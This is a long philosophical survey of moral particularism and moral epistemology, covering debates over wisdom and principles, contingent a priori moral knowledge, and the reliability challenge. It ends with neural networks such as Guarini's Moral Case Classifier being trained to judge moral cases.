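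Leibowitz quotes McKeever and Ridge as saying that the wise person "already knows and indeed can articulate" all the considerations that might be in play. A weaker version of the argument would say that this person grasps the principles only implicitly.

Schroeder doubts that particularists have to accept the first step. McKeever and Ridge say they must because particularists aren't moral sceptics. But someone can think that people know many moral facts without thinking that anyone could judge correctly in all new circumstances. Schroeder finds McKeever and Ridge's appeal to fiction more persuasive, since readers do seem able to judge what characters do in very unfamiliar worlds.

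Schroeder's deeper objection is to the third step. McKeever and Ridge accept that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, and that almost anything can undermine that evidence. A detective might learn who committed a burglary from mud on a boot, a missed train or a dog that stayed quiet. No manageable list could cover all the possible evidence of burglary, yet detectives sometimes know who did it. If people can know things without a manageable list of possible evidence, it isn't clear why they would need a manageable list of possible moral reasons. This seems to me the best reply to the argument, though McKeever and Ridge could still look for a relevant difference between evidence and moral reasons.

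Tsu adds that a wise person needs to notice only the relevant features that are present, and these are usually few. An experienced art critic can notice what matters in a painting even if there is no end to what could matter in paintings generally. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the critic picks out the few features that matter from the countless features every painting has. Tsu answers that people learn to do this as competent users of concepts within a shared form of life.

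McKeever and Ridge also have an earlier argument for hedged principles, from which they later remove the hedges. An example is the principle that if an act would be pleasant, and nothing else about the situation explains why this is no reason to do it, then its pleasantness is a reason to do it. They argue that nobody could draw a justified moral conclusion from limited information unless principles like this were true. Schroeder compares this with ordinary induction. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, but it is far from clear that this requires a true principle that, other things being equal, a hundred white swans mean that all swans are white.

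### Wendy and the motorcyclist

Leibowitz attacks the checklist model more directly. If the model describes how a wise person thinks, it needs psychological evidence, which McKeever and Ridge don't provide. It also makes moral knowledge all or nothing. Most of us don't have the complete list, so on this model we could never work out for ourselves that a particular act was wrong. Leibowitz points out that nobody needs a complete list of possible dangers to know that something is dangerous. If we can work out that an act is wrong without a complete list, then perhaps wise people do what we do and are better at it.

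A person could know particular verdicts through a skill instead of principles. Someone who learned to ride a motorcycle off-road on one kind of terrain will cope with slightly different terrain, and will probably learn faster than a beginner on very different terrain. A skill of moral judgment should extend to new cases in the same gradual way. To test whether wisdom has to extend further, Leibowitz imagines Wendy, who judges as reliably as Wanda in familiar and fairly similar surroundings but can't form any moral judgment in radically alien ones. It would be odd to insist that Wendy isn't wise. And if Wanda's only information about the aliens were a computer's list of every particle's position in their world, few people would expect her to know which of their acts were wrong.

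McKeever and Ridge could say that they never meant to describe conscious thinking. Elsewhere in the book they say that their generalism is compatible with psychological theories that people classify things by comparing them with typical examples. So the checklist may be an idealized reconstruction, or it may describe an unconscious process. Leibowitz answers that an explanation has to be true, so a reconstruction that doesn't match how people think can't explain what they know. The claim that people use an unconscious checklist would also need evidence, and it wouldn't fit the claim that wise people can articulate everything on the checklist.

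These replies show that the possibility of wisdom doesn't settle whether good judges rely on principles. Good judges might still follow implicit principles without being able to state them, as people do when they order adjectives. To settle the question, we would have to find out how good judges actually judge.

### How Jane knows

Leibowitz also offers a positive account, which starts by separating two things that philosophers might want to explain. One is how moral knowledge is possible at all. The other is how a particular person, Jane, knows that a particular act is right. Leibowitz thinks that the question about Jane is much easier, and compares it to asking how John knows that his friend Jim is distressed. Here are some ordinary answers:

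- John knows that Jim has had bad news.
- John noticed that Jim was restless and couldn't concentrate.
- John is a very sensitive person.
- Bill told John, and Bill is extremely reliable about such things.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about how anyone can know what is in another mind, but in everyday life we would accept any of these answers. None of them guarantees that John knows, and no exceptionless principle we could add would guarantee it either. Jim's distress presumably depends on the state of his brain, but John can know about the distress without knowing anything about brains.

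Leibowitz gives matching answers for Jane. She may know that the act was compassionate. She may have examined the situation carefully, understood what was at stake and been in a similar situation before. She may be a very caring person, or she may have heard about the act from Berta, who is reliable about such things. In normal conversation these answers would explain how Jane knows, and none mentions a principle.

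The answer about compassion differs from the others because the act's being compassionate may also explain why it was right. Jane's being a caring person may explain how she knows the act was right, but not why it was right. Leibowitz concludes that we can explain how someone knows a fact by saying that they know something that explains the fact. For example, suppose a donation was right because the donor was neither stingy nor extravagant. If Jane knows this, it may explain how she knows that the donation was right. It doesn't follow that every act that is neither stingy nor extravagant is right. So if particularists can explain why acts are right without principles, they can also explain this kind of knowledge without them.

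Leibowitz doubts that there is anything informative to say about all cases of moral knowledge at once. We can say that in every case the person gets it right, but this is trivial. Leibowitz treats it as a template to fill in for each case. For example, Jane gets it right in one case because she knows that the donor wasn't stingy, and in another because she knows that somebody was neither fearful nor overconfident.

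A generalist may object that these explanations are incomplete and satisfy us only because we silently add a principle. Leibowitz accepts that we leave a lot unsaid. But nobody yet knows an exceptionless principle that would complete these explanations, so listeners can't be adding one. An explanation of Jane's knowledge also doesn't have to tell other people how to get moral knowledge, just as a standard doesn't have to be a guide.

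I find this convincing as an account of how we talk about Jane. However, most of the answers assume that some people can tell right from wrong. Jane's caring nature helps explain why she noticed something her less caring brother missed, if there was something to notice. The answer about Berta raises the same question about Berta. Moral judgment also differs from the case of John and Jim, as Leibowitz acknowledges. Jim's distress makes him restless, so John can detect it by its effects, whereas the rightness of an act may have no effects.

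Leibowitz suggests that if we can explain many particular cases of moral knowledge, we may have less reason to be puzzled about how such knowledge is possible. This begs the question against a sceptic, as Leibowitz admits, because explaining how someone knows something assumes that they know it. But Leibowitz hopes that people who start from ordinary explanations will no longer feel they must argue on the sceptic's terms.

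### Contingent facts known a priori

Dancy makes the bolder claim that people can know basic moral facts a priori, even though these facts are contingent. He uses "basic moral facts" to mean facts about what is a reason for what in a particular case, such as the fact that Ben's having borrowed the book is a reason for him to return it to Clara.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* explains, a priori knowledge doesn't rest on experience, beyond any needed to understand the claim. Anyone who understands "all bachelors are unmarried" can see that it is true. Even if all bachelors were untidy, someone would have to visit some bachelors or hear about them to know it. Knowledge that does rest on experience is a posteriori.

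If holism is true, basic moral facts are contingent in two ways. Ben might never have borrowed the book, in which case his borrowing it couldn't have been a reason for anything. He might also have borrowed it and still had no reason to return it to Clara, because she might have stolen it.

It is unusual to claim a priori knowledge of facts like this, because we normally have to check facts that could have been otherwise. One exception is Saul Kripke's example of someone who defines "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. They then know without measuring that the stick was one metre long at that time, even though heating it would have made it longer. But this person has learned very little about the stick, whereas Ben seems to learn something important about what to do.

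Generalists can avoid the unusual combination of a priori knowledge and contingent truth. On McKeever and Ridge's view, we know a priori the necessary truth that any act with a certain feature is wrong, and we know from experience the contingent truth that this act has the feature. The verdict follows from the two. Particularists have no principle to supply the a priori part. They could say that moral knowledge is entirely a posteriori, but many philosophers doubt that anyone could discover by observation alone that an act was wrong.

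Dancy argues for the a priori part with an example. Suppose I see that someone is in distress, and I conclude that this is a reason to go gently with her. I learn of the distress through my senses, but even after I have all the information they can provide, I still have to decide which facts are reasons, and for what. I may remember that distress was a reason to go gently on other occasions, but this shows only that it is probably a reason now, and I must have recognized it as a reason on those occasions too. Dancy concludes that the knowledge must be a priori, since it isn't a posteriori.

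The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two gaps in this argument. First, Dancy seems to assume that if I reason from past conclusions that I knew a priori, my new conclusion is also a priori. But if I add many pairs of even numbers, get an even number each time, and infer from these results that two even numbers always have an even sum, my conclusion rests on experience, even though I worked out each sum a priori. Second, Dancy seems to assume that a judgment that doesn't rely on past experience can't be a posteriori. But when I see that a traffic light is red, my belief rests on what I am experiencing now. Dancy would say that recognizing a reason goes beyond what I experience, but so does concluding from seashells on a mountain that the sea once covered it, and nobody thinks geologists know that a priori.

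McKeever and Ridge grant that people may know some contingent facts a priori, perhaps even facts that are contingent in a deeper way than the length of Kripke's stick. But they object that, even with Dancy's examples, these cases are too limited to support a whole account of moral knowledge, so Dancy's combination doesn't give particularists what they need. They also reject Dancy's appeal to a distinction between positive and negative dependence. A belief depends positively on experience if experience supports it, and negatively if experience could undermine it. Ben's belief that he has a reason to return the book depends on experience at least negatively, since he would give it up if he learned about the theft. To be a priori, the belief would also have to get no support from experience. That is hard to accept, because part of what Ben believes is that he borrowed the book, and he knows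 this from memory.

In *Are basic moral facts both contingent and a priori?*, Dancy (2008) responds by returning to a claim that McKeever and Ridge had left alone, that basic moral facts are clearly contingent. The argument for this claim is the holist one that the same feature would not be a reason if a necessary enabler were missing.

Whether a fact about someone's reasons is contingent may depend on how much we include in the fact. "Ben's borrowing the book is a reason for him to return it" is contingent. But "In circumstances exactly like Ben's, borrowing a book is a reason to return it" is necessary if true, because supervenience rules out an exactly similar case in which borrowing isn't a reason. Particularists could then divide up moral knowledge much as generalists do. Ben would know his circumstances from experience and would know a priori what they give him reason to do.

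Leibowitz makes a related proposal that supervenience conditionals, which are necessary truths but not principles, could supply the a priori part of moral knowledge. Leibowitz admits that nobody could use one to deduce a verdict, but replies that nobody can yet use McKeever and Ridge's principles either, since nobody has found them. This makes the two sides equal only for now, because people might one day discover a short principle, whereas using a supervenience conditional would require knowing every detail of a situation, which people never will.

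Leibowitz also suggests that people have a priori knowledge of some statements that allow exceptions, such as that keeping a promise normally makes an act right. Nobody can deduce a verdict from such a statement, but it could help explain how someone knows one. This suggestion is more realistic, because people do know such things, but it brings particularists very close to generalists who accept hedged principles. Little avoids relying on a priori knowledge here by treating "lying is wrong" as a rule of thumb that experience supports, like the advice to learner drivers.

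Ben needs to know only the part of his circumstances that matters. If he can say what that part is, for instance that he borrowed the book and that Clara had a right to it, what he knows a priori begins to look like a principle about borrowing. A particularist will say that Ben can recognize that his circumstances give him a reason without being able to say which parts matter. He might well be right about the book, but he would find it hard to tell whether he had overlooked a disabler.

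## Whether reliable verdicts answer the reliability challenge

Suppose that Ben has overlooked nothing, and that he usually judges cases like this one correctly without using principles. A moral realist might hope that people like Ben help answer the reliability challenge, the demand to explain why moral beliefs tend to be true even though moral facts cause nothing. Many of the facts Ben responds to do have effects. Clara's theft left a library stamp inside the cover, a gap on a shelf and perhaps a guilty look. If the right verdict depends on facts like these, and Ben notices them, his success may not seem very mysterious.

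### If Clara had bought the book

The case for this answer starts from the contingency of verdicts. On the standard semantics, any belief in a necessary truth counts as sensitive, but a verdict can fail to be sensitive. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) divides moral truths into those it calls explanatorily basic, which are necessary and include the supervenience conditionals, and the rest, which are contingent. People mostly discuss the contingent ones, such as that Hitler was wicked.

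Ben's verdict is that it would be wrong to return the book to Clara. To test it for sensitivity, we look for the nearest possible world in which returning the book isn't wrong, and ask what Ben believes there:

1. Returning the book is in fact wrong, because Clara stole it from the library.
2. Worlds with different moral standards, if there are any, are more distant than worlds in which Clara came by the book honestly.
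3. So if returning the book hadn't been wrong, Clara wouldn't have stolen it.
4. If Clara hadn't stolen it, there would have been no library stamp, and Ben would have seen nothing wrong with returning it.
5. So if returning the book hadn't been wrong, Ben wouldn't have believed that it was.

Ben could have failed this test. Suppose he believes Clara stole the book only because a neighbour who dislikes her told him so, and the neighbour would have said so even if she had bought it. Clara did steal the book, so his verdict is true. But if she had bought it, Ben would still have thought it wrong to return it to her.

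Ben can pass this test even if moral facts cause nothing. Clarke-Doane and Baras say that beliefs about causally inert facts can be as secure as beliefs about the ordinary facts underneath them, because both kinds of fact vary with whatever shaped the beliefs. Ben's verdict and the wrongness of returning the book both vary with the theft. If good judges pass this test in most of the cases they meet, their accuracy seems not to be luck.

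### What the test holds fixed

Step 2 keeps the moral standards the same while the facts about Clara change. The test therefore shows that Ben keeps track of theft, but not why he draws the right moral conclusion from it.

Suppose Ben's cousin Dora thinks that borrowers must always return things to the lender, even if the lender is a thief. She therefore judges that Ben should return the book to Clara. She can run the same test using her own standards. By those standards, if her verdict had been false, that would have been because Ben had borrowed the book from someone else. Dora would have known this and judged differently, so by her standards her verdict is as sensitive as Ben's. At least one of them is mistaken, but nobody can use the test to find out which without first assuming some moral standards.

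A little notation makes the gap clearer. Let *f*(*N*) be the correct verdict on an act whose complete non-moral description is *N*, so that each supervenience conditional gives one value of *f*. Let *g*(*N*) be the verdict that Ben would reach if he knew the facts in *N* that bear on the case. Let *S* be the actual situation, in which Clara stole the book, and *B* the nearest one in which she bought it. Ben's verdict is true and sensitive if he can tell *S* from *B* and if:

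*g*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) = wrong

*g*(*B*) = *f*(*B*) = not wrong

Ben's eyesight helps explain how he can tell *S* from *B*. But the test assumes the two equations without explaining them. Ben is reliable only if *g* agrees with *f* on most of the situations he is likely to meet, and realists have to explain this agreement.

Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, finds a similar problem in an exchange between Gilbert Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon. An onlooker sees children torturing a cat and thinks this is wrong. Sturgeon argued that if it hadn't been wrong, the onlooker would have noticed a difference, because the children would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat. Faraci points out that supervenience makes it impossible to remove the wrongness without also changing some non-moral facts, and the onlooker may be responding only to those.

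Faraci suggests using a convincing fake instead, such as a mechanical cat and holographic flames. The onlooker would still have the experience of seeing something wrong. Likewise, if a friend of Clara's had stamped her own book with a fake library stamp as a joke, Ben would have thought it wrong to return it. His verdict depends on how the non-moral facts appear to him.

We could try to test Ben's standards by supposing, *per impossibile*, that stealing from libraries made no difference to what borrowers should do. Ben would presumably still have thought that it did. Clarke-Doane replies in *Debunking Arguments* that this kind of insensitivity is widespread. If atoms arranged like a chair had failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed in chairs, and hardly anyone gives up that belief as a result. This is a good reason not to hold the insensitivity against Ben, but it doesn't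 explain why *f* and *g* agree.

### Could Ben easily have been wrong?

Safety is more useful here because beliefs in necessary truths can be unsafe. Clarke-Doane and Baras add that a safe method must avoid false beliefs about similar enough questions. Someone might work out restaurant tips with bad rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. Their answer of $2.00 couldn't have been false, and the rules would always have produced it. But the belief is unsafe, because the same rules could easily have given a wrong answer for another bill.

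Ben's verdict could be unsafe in two ways. The facts might easily have been different without his noticing, for example if Clara nearly bought the book and he never checks for stamps. Or he might easily have judged the same facts differently, perhaps because he likes Clara and hates awkward conversations. His belief in the supervenience conditional behind the verdict could be unsafe only in the second way, since the conditional couldn't have been false. So the safety of that belief depends on how easily he could have acquired different moral dispositions.

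Some moral dispositions may be very hard to avoid. Clarke-Doane notices an irony in arguments like Sharon Street's, which claim that evolution would have given people certain moral beliefs whether or not they were true. If evolution was bound to make people think that they should feed their children, they couldn't easily have thought otherwise, and if that belief is also a necessary truth, it is safe.

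Clarke-Doane also puts this in terms of probability. Let *p* be a basic moral truth, and let *b* be the fact that people believe it. Since *p* is necessary, Pr(*p*) = 1. If evolution made the belief almost inevitable, Pr(*b*) is close to 1, and so is Pr(*p* and *b*). People were therefore almost certain to have a true belief.

But this calculation assumes that *p* is true. If evolution had made people almost certain to believe some necessary falsehood *q*, then Pr(*q*) would be 0 and they would have been almost certain to be wrong. Someone who already accepts *p* can use the calculation to show that the belief is stable, but it doesn't explain why people ended up with a stable true belief instead of a stable false one.

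Evolution also seems unlikely to have fixed people's moral beliefs about stolen library books. Schechter observes that many past and present groups have had false moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote a suggestion by Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong that cultural selection may "easily result in divergent moral systems", and allow that our moral beliefs may be unsafe if whatever explains them could easily have been different.

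Holism makes safety harder to achieve, because cases that look alike can differ morally. Clara might have taken the book from a box the library had put out for recycling, or stolen it back from someone who had stolen it from her. If Ben could easily have misjudged these cases, his correct verdict about the actual book may be unsafe. Someone who applied a principle about entitlement could get the whole group of cases right if the principle were true, or all of them wrong if it were false.

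### A regress for moral perception

Ben doesn't believe the supervenience conditional behind his verdict, since no human being could think anything that long. He has at most a disposition to go from facts like these to a verdict. If this disposition is part of perception, it might seem easier to explain than a belief in a principle. Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, restates an earlier argument against this hope:

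1. People infer moral experiences from non-moral ones, in a broad sense of "infer" that includes unconscious processing.
2. If someone infers a moral experience from a non-moral one and gains knowledge by doing so, they must know that the non-moral feature implies the moral one.
3. Knowledge of implications like this, which Faraci calls moral bridge principles, depends on moral knowledge that isn't perceptual.
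4. So perceptual moral knowledge depends on moral knowledge that isn't perceptual.

Faraci supports the third premise with a regress argument. We can learn by perception that a smell means rain, because we can experience both the smell and the rain and notice that they go together. To learn in the same way that burning cats is wrong, a person would have to experience both cat-burning and wrongness and notice that they go together. But by the first two premises, their experiences of wrongness would already depend on some other bridge principle, such as that causing suffering is wrong. If they learned that principle by perception too, they would need yet another one.

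Particularists have to reject the second premise, because Ben is supposed to know no bridge principles. Werner (2018), in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge*, rejects it too. Werner can easily tell a piano from an acoustic guitar but has no beliefs about which qualities of tone and timbre make the difference. He suggests that a person can gain moral knowledge either by knowing the bridge principle or by having unconscious states that let them move reliably from non-moral to moral information. The second option describes Ben fairly well and doesn't require him to have learned any principles.

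Faraci accepts this for the sake of argument, but says realists must then explain why the unconscious states are reliable. In his example, Sam believes that a particular cat-burning is wrong because he has an intuition that burning cats is wrong. Diane has no such intuition, but an unconscious state makes her see the act as wrong. Suppose Sam's culture gave him his intuition in a way that prevents him from knowing the act is wrong. If the same culture gave Diane her unconscious state in the same way, it would be very odd to say that she knows and Sam doesn't.

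We can usually explain why ordinary perception is reliable. Someone who mistakes a guitar for a piano can look at the instrument, and people learn to recognise chairs through a long process of correction. Faraci also considers seeing water as H₂O, which is harder to explain, but somebody could eventually connect water with what they see through an electron microscope. In the moral case, there is no comparable independent way of detecting wrongness. Faraci makes a possible exception for philosophers who think "wrong" is definable in natural terms, since knowing the meaning of the word might then be enough, but this explanation isn't available to the realists who face the reliability challenge.

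*The Mystery of Moral Perception* (Crow 2014) argues against non-naturalists who believe in moral perception, but its argument fits particularists especially well. Crow grants that people who perceive moral properties may not *believe* any bridge principles, but says that they must still "reliably follow" them. When you hold a tomato, its roundness affects your hand, and Crow compares touch to a Xerox machine that copies what is there. Wrongness doesn't affect anybody's senses, so perception has to add it. People whose perceptual systems added rightness whenever they saw someone torturing a baby would be badly mistaken, however good their eyesight.

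Particularists may object that Ben's dispositions needn't follow anything as neat as a principle. Crow's argument still works if we replace principles with supervenience conditionals. Ben's dispositions must still link facts to verdicts in the way the true conditionals do, and something ought to explain how they manage to do so.

Crow also considers the objection that ordinary perception adds to what the senses receive. We see a tomato as having a round back, although only the front affects our eyes. Crow finds it plausible that this is easier to explain than moral perception, but doesn't argue for that claim. One obvious difference is that anyone who doubts the back is round can turn the tomato over.

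### Does a missing explanation matter?

Clarke-Doane and Baras question whether the lack of an explanation gives Ben any reason to doubt his verdict. They defend a principle called Modal Security:

*If evidence undermines our belief that P, then it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.*

Undermining a belief means taking away its justification without showing that it is false. If you learn that you hold a belief because you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either it or its opposite, you should give the belief up. This is consistent with Modal Security, because you could easily have come to believe the opposite. But learning that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs doesn't seem to be evidence that those beliefs are insensitive or unsafe. If it isn't, and if Modal Security is true, then learning this can't undermine our moral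 beliefs.

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, offer several counterexamples. In one, Lois has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture, about sums of prime numbers, is true. She then discovers that a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide whether to give her this intuition or the opposite one. She could reason that the conjecture is a necessary truth, and so her belief is sensitive, but this would be a terrible reason to keep the belief.

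Lois's belief is unsafe, because the coin could easily have landed the other way. To show that safety isn't enough either, Korman and Locke describe Jack, who believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber because some Martians told him so. He then learns that the Martians had done no physics and just liked the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they couldn't easily have told him anything else. Given the laws of physics, the streaks also couldn't easily have had another cause. Given what Jack believes, his belief is safe, but he clearly ought to give it up. Korman and Locke conclude that he ought to do so once he learns that his belief has no explanatory connection with the facts.

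Clarke-Doane and Baras answer a similar case, about a computer that generates prime numbers, by asking which method the person used. Jack's method could be described as "believing whatever the Martians say because they like the sound of it", which would produce many false beliefs about other particles. On that description, his belief is unsafe after all. They admit that nobody has settled how to tell one method from another, and that moral beliefs can therefore count as safe or unsafe depending on how we describe the method. Ben's belief may be safe if his method is using the moral sense he has, but it may not be if his method is absorbing the outlook of whoever brings him up, because different families could have given him different outlooks.

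Clarke-Doane and Baras also think that cases like Jack's mislead us, because in ordinary life a belief with no connection to the facts is usually unreliable too. If you hallucinate a glass of water, you would probably have done so whether or not there was one in front of you. They argue that unreliability is what matters, and that a belief can be connected to the facts without being reliable. For example, every explanation implies every logical truth, so any explanation of your belief in a logical truth implies that truth. But if you believe it because an authority tossed a coin to decide what to tell you, your belief is still unsafe.

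Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, object instead that no version of the principle is both plausible and strong enough. They accept that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking that the belief is secure, meaning both safe and sensitive. But this doesn't protect moral beliefs. Suppose Dan promised to meet Dustin for lunch and believes he ought to. He thinks this belief is safe because he thinks that such obligations depend on things like promises and friends in need, and he would have noticed if those had been different. His view about what obligations depend on is itself a moral belief, so if something undermines all his moral beliefs, it also undermines his reason for thinking that the belief about lunch is safe. Korman and Locke call this "defeat trickles up".

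A stronger principle would require the evidence to show that the belief is *not* secure. This would protect Dan, but it gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose a stranger tells you that worms are insects, and you believe it because a friend vouches for the stranger. If you then learn that your friend is unreliable, you should drop the belief, even though you have no evidence that the stranger is unreliable.

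This objection applies to the test of Ben's verdict. To show that his verdict is sensitive, he has to assume that Clara's theft makes it wrong to return the book. On Korman and Locke's view, Ben loses the right to rely on his moral beliefs once he concedes that moral facts have nothing to do with why he holds them. They don't object that he begs the question, because people could hardly know anything if they could never rely on beliefs that someone else doubts.

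Even if Modal Security is true, it implies only that Ben may keep his beliefs. Realists still could not explain why people's moral beliefs are mostly true, and Schechter considers this by far the most pressing epistemic objection to their view.

### Connie and the bell

Lutz thinks that knowledge requires an explanatory connection, and argues that reliability can't replace it. In his example, a stage hypnotist makes Connie believe that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen whenever she hears a bell. The hypnotist chose the claim at random and thinks it is false. Connie's method can produce only this belief, which Lutz treats as a necessary truth, so her belief is both safe and sensitive. But she still seems to be right by accident.

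Lutz proposes a condition on non-inferential knowledge, meaning knowledge a person hasn't inferred from anything else. Some explanation must directly link the fact they know to the mental states their belief rests on. Non-natural moral facts don't explain anybody's mental states, so if the condition is correct, nobody has non-inferential knowledge of them. Even perfect reliability wouldn't help, since Connie is right every time the bell rings and still lacks knowledge.

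A generalist can say that Ben infers his verdict from a principle, so only his belief in the principle has to meet the condition. A particularist who says that Ben simply recognises that returning the book is wrong has to meet it for every verdict. If Lutz is right, neither can meet the condition, and I don't see why failing more often makes particularists worse off.

Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, suggests how perception could supply the missing connection. An experience may need some explanatory link to badness in order to represent it. If so, the same link could help explain why people who rely on such experiences are reliable. A particularist could accept this because it doesn't involve principles. But Werner acknowledges that his proposal depends on an unsettled theory of how moral experiences get their content. The theory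 would have to explain how a property that causes nothing could help determine what an experience represents, which is about as puzzling as how people could know about such a property.

### Is survival always good?

David Enoch offers realists a more direct explanation. Roughly, evolution "aims at" survival and reproduction, and survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution therefore pushed people towards valuing something that really is valuable, although its value didn't cause them to value it. Korman and Locke set out a version of this reasoning, using the belief that it is good to feed one's children:

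1. Survival is at least somewhat good, and so are acts that promote it, insofar as they do. Feeding children couldn't easily have failed to promote their survival, so it couldn't easily have failed to be good.
2. Believing that it is good to feed their children makes people more likely to do it, and children who are fed are more likely to live long enough to reproduce. So people couldn't easily have failed to have this belief.
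3. So people couldn't easily have been wrong about whether it is good to feed their children.

A holist can't accept the first step as it stands. "Survival is at least somewhat good" looks like a contributory principle, and a holist will expect it to have exceptions. Suppose a dying patient is in agony and begs the doctors to stop treating her. The fact that a drug would keep her alive another week may then be a reason not to give it to her. Someone like Ross could reply that her survival still counts for something but her suffering outweighs it. A holist who agreed would be conceding that this case is not an exception to the principle.

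Dancy could add survival to the "privileged few" reasons that never vary, as his 2004 thesis allows. But the explanation of people's reliability would then rest on a principle, even if they didn't use it themselves.

A holist would do better to say that survival usually counts in favour of an act, and did so in most of the situations that shaped human evolution. Enoch is trying to explain why moral beliefs tend to be true, so he can allow some exceptions. Suppose survival counts in favour of an act in 95 cases out of 100. Someone who always treated it as a reason in favour would be right about it 95 times, and evolution might explain why people treat it this way.

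But particularists usually claim that good judges recognise many of the exceptions too. If a good judge is right in 99 of the 100 cases, Enoch's explanation doesn't cover the four exceptions that the judge gets right. Evolution may have made people care about survival, but that doesn't explain how anyone knows when survival doesn't count. A generalist can add that people start with a few true principles and work out what follows from them. For a particularist, past cases suggest what may matter in a new one but never settle it, so a few true starting points guarantee little about new cases.

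### How much has to match?

Particularists may also have more to explain, because without principles there are endlessly many separate conditionals for people's dispositions to match. In the earlier example of acts with ten yes-or-no features, suppose that the correct verdicts follow one of the 472 rules that depend on at most two features. A community that picked one of these rules at random would have a 1 in 472 chance of getting every verdict right. If the correct verdicts instead follow no rule, and the community decides on each of the 1,024 combinations by tossing a coin, its chance of getting even 60% of them right is less than one in ten billion. Moderate reliability without principles could therefore be a much more striking coincidence than complete accuracy with them.

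I think the best reply is that Ben doesn't have a separate disposition for each conditional. He has a finite mind and limited experience, and he extends what he has learned to new cases by some sense of which cases are alike. This works if acts that seem alike to him usually have the same moral status, and that condition isn't a principle. Realists then mainly have to explain why people's sense of moral similarity fits the moral facts as well as it does. Generalists have to explain something very similar, namely why the principles people find plausible tend to be true. They also need people to be good at judging when a principle applies.

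Particularists can give this reply only if they accept that morality is orderly enough for similar cases to guide judgment, so it isn't available to someone who thinks that any feature might reverse any verdict without any pattern. More moderate particularists can also borrow an argument from Enoch. Evolution and upbringing may have given people a sense of similarity that is sensitive to harm, need and trust, and these may usually matter even if they don't always matter in the same way.

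This would put particularists in about the same position as generalists. It would explain a rough match between people's dispositions and the moral facts, provided that harm, need and trust do usually matter, but it wouldn't explain how good judges get the exceptions right. Those judges may have learned from practice. But a person who misjudges a loan usually finds out only because someone else judges it differently, and realists have yet to explain why that other person should be right.

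## Whether systems trained only on cases are particularists

A learner can be trained to judge acts using only other people's verdicts. It could, for example, be a neural network, which is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Someone feeds it descriptions of acts, coded as numbers, and a training program compares its outputs with a teacher's verdicts. The program changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the verdicts, then repeats this many times. Nobody has to write down a moral principle. If the network then classifies new acts correctly, particularists may see it as a working model of what they say people can do.

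### Dancy and Churchland on networks

In 1999, Dancy pointed to neural networks to answer the charge that particularists can't explain how anyone learns right from wrong. The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, splits this suggestion into two claims: that networks might be able to apply what they learned from old cases to new ones, and that they might do this without general rules, principles or standards of any kind. A network does need some rules, such as the one for adjusting its weights, but these aren't moral rules.

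*Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (Churchland 1998) gives a similar account of people, in which moral knowledge is a set of skills stored in the connections between brain cells. Churchland's model is a network that learns from photographs to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a few named people from each other. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in the network's middle layer, and after training, similar faces produce similar patterns. Churchland conjectures that moral training organizes part of the brain in the same way, so that it separates morally significant acts from insignificant ones, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then kinds of bad act such as lying and betrayal. On this view, each kind has a prototype, and people classify a new act by the prototype it most resembles.

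If this is right, moral arguments are rarely deductions from shared principles. In Churchland's example, two people argue about abortion. One compares the fetus to a mindless bunch of cells, the other to a tiny person, and each hopes to move the other towards a different prototype. Dancy similarly holds that people who disagree about Ben's book can argue by comparing it with other cases.

Generalists can accept much of this. As with Rosch's birds, being similar enough to a typical betrayal is a pattern, even if nobody can state it. Churchland also describes training as gradually imposing a function on a network's inputs and outputs, and a function seems similar to a rule.

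### A rule made of weights

Harman and Kulkarni hold that trained networks encode principles in their weights. A very small network shows how this could work. Recall the formula on which pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is malicious, where *p* is 1 if the act gives someone pleasure and *m* is 1 if the pleasure is malicious. A network with two units in its middle layer can compute the same thing:

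- *h*₁ = *p*
- *h*₂ = the larger of 0 and *p* + *m* − 1
- *c* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

For the picnic, *p* is 1 and *m* is 0, so *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *c* is 1. For the bully, *p* and *m* are both 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 1 and *c* is −1. If nobody gets any pleasure, *c* is 0.

A network of this shape could learn suitable weights from examples, without anyone telling it about malice. Pleasure would then count for some acts and against others, as holists expect. But anyone who looked at the weights could work out the rule, which is short and has no exceptions. So a network can fit holism and still encode something like a principle.

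Real networks are much harder to read. To find out whether they contain principles, someone has to train one and look inside.

### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini has been training neural networks on moral cases since 2006. Graff (2024) reports that an early network learned from the moral intuitions of 60 college students and extended them to new examples with some accuracy. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) concluded that networks might be able to classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was harder. Reclassification matters because people often revise a verdict after thinking about another case.

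The best-documented network is the Moral Case Classifier, which Guarini describes in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include one or more of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and one or more of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. For example, the correct output is "impermissible" if Jill kills Jack to make money, but "permissible" if she kills him to defend herself and other innocent people, and many lives are saved.

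The network has 57 units. Eight input units receive one phrase at a time, coded as a pattern of eight numbers. They feed 24 hidden units, which build up a representation of the case. After each phrase, 24 context units copy the hidden units' values and feed them back when the next phrase arrives, so they work as a short-term memory. One output unit classifies the act, with a target of 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

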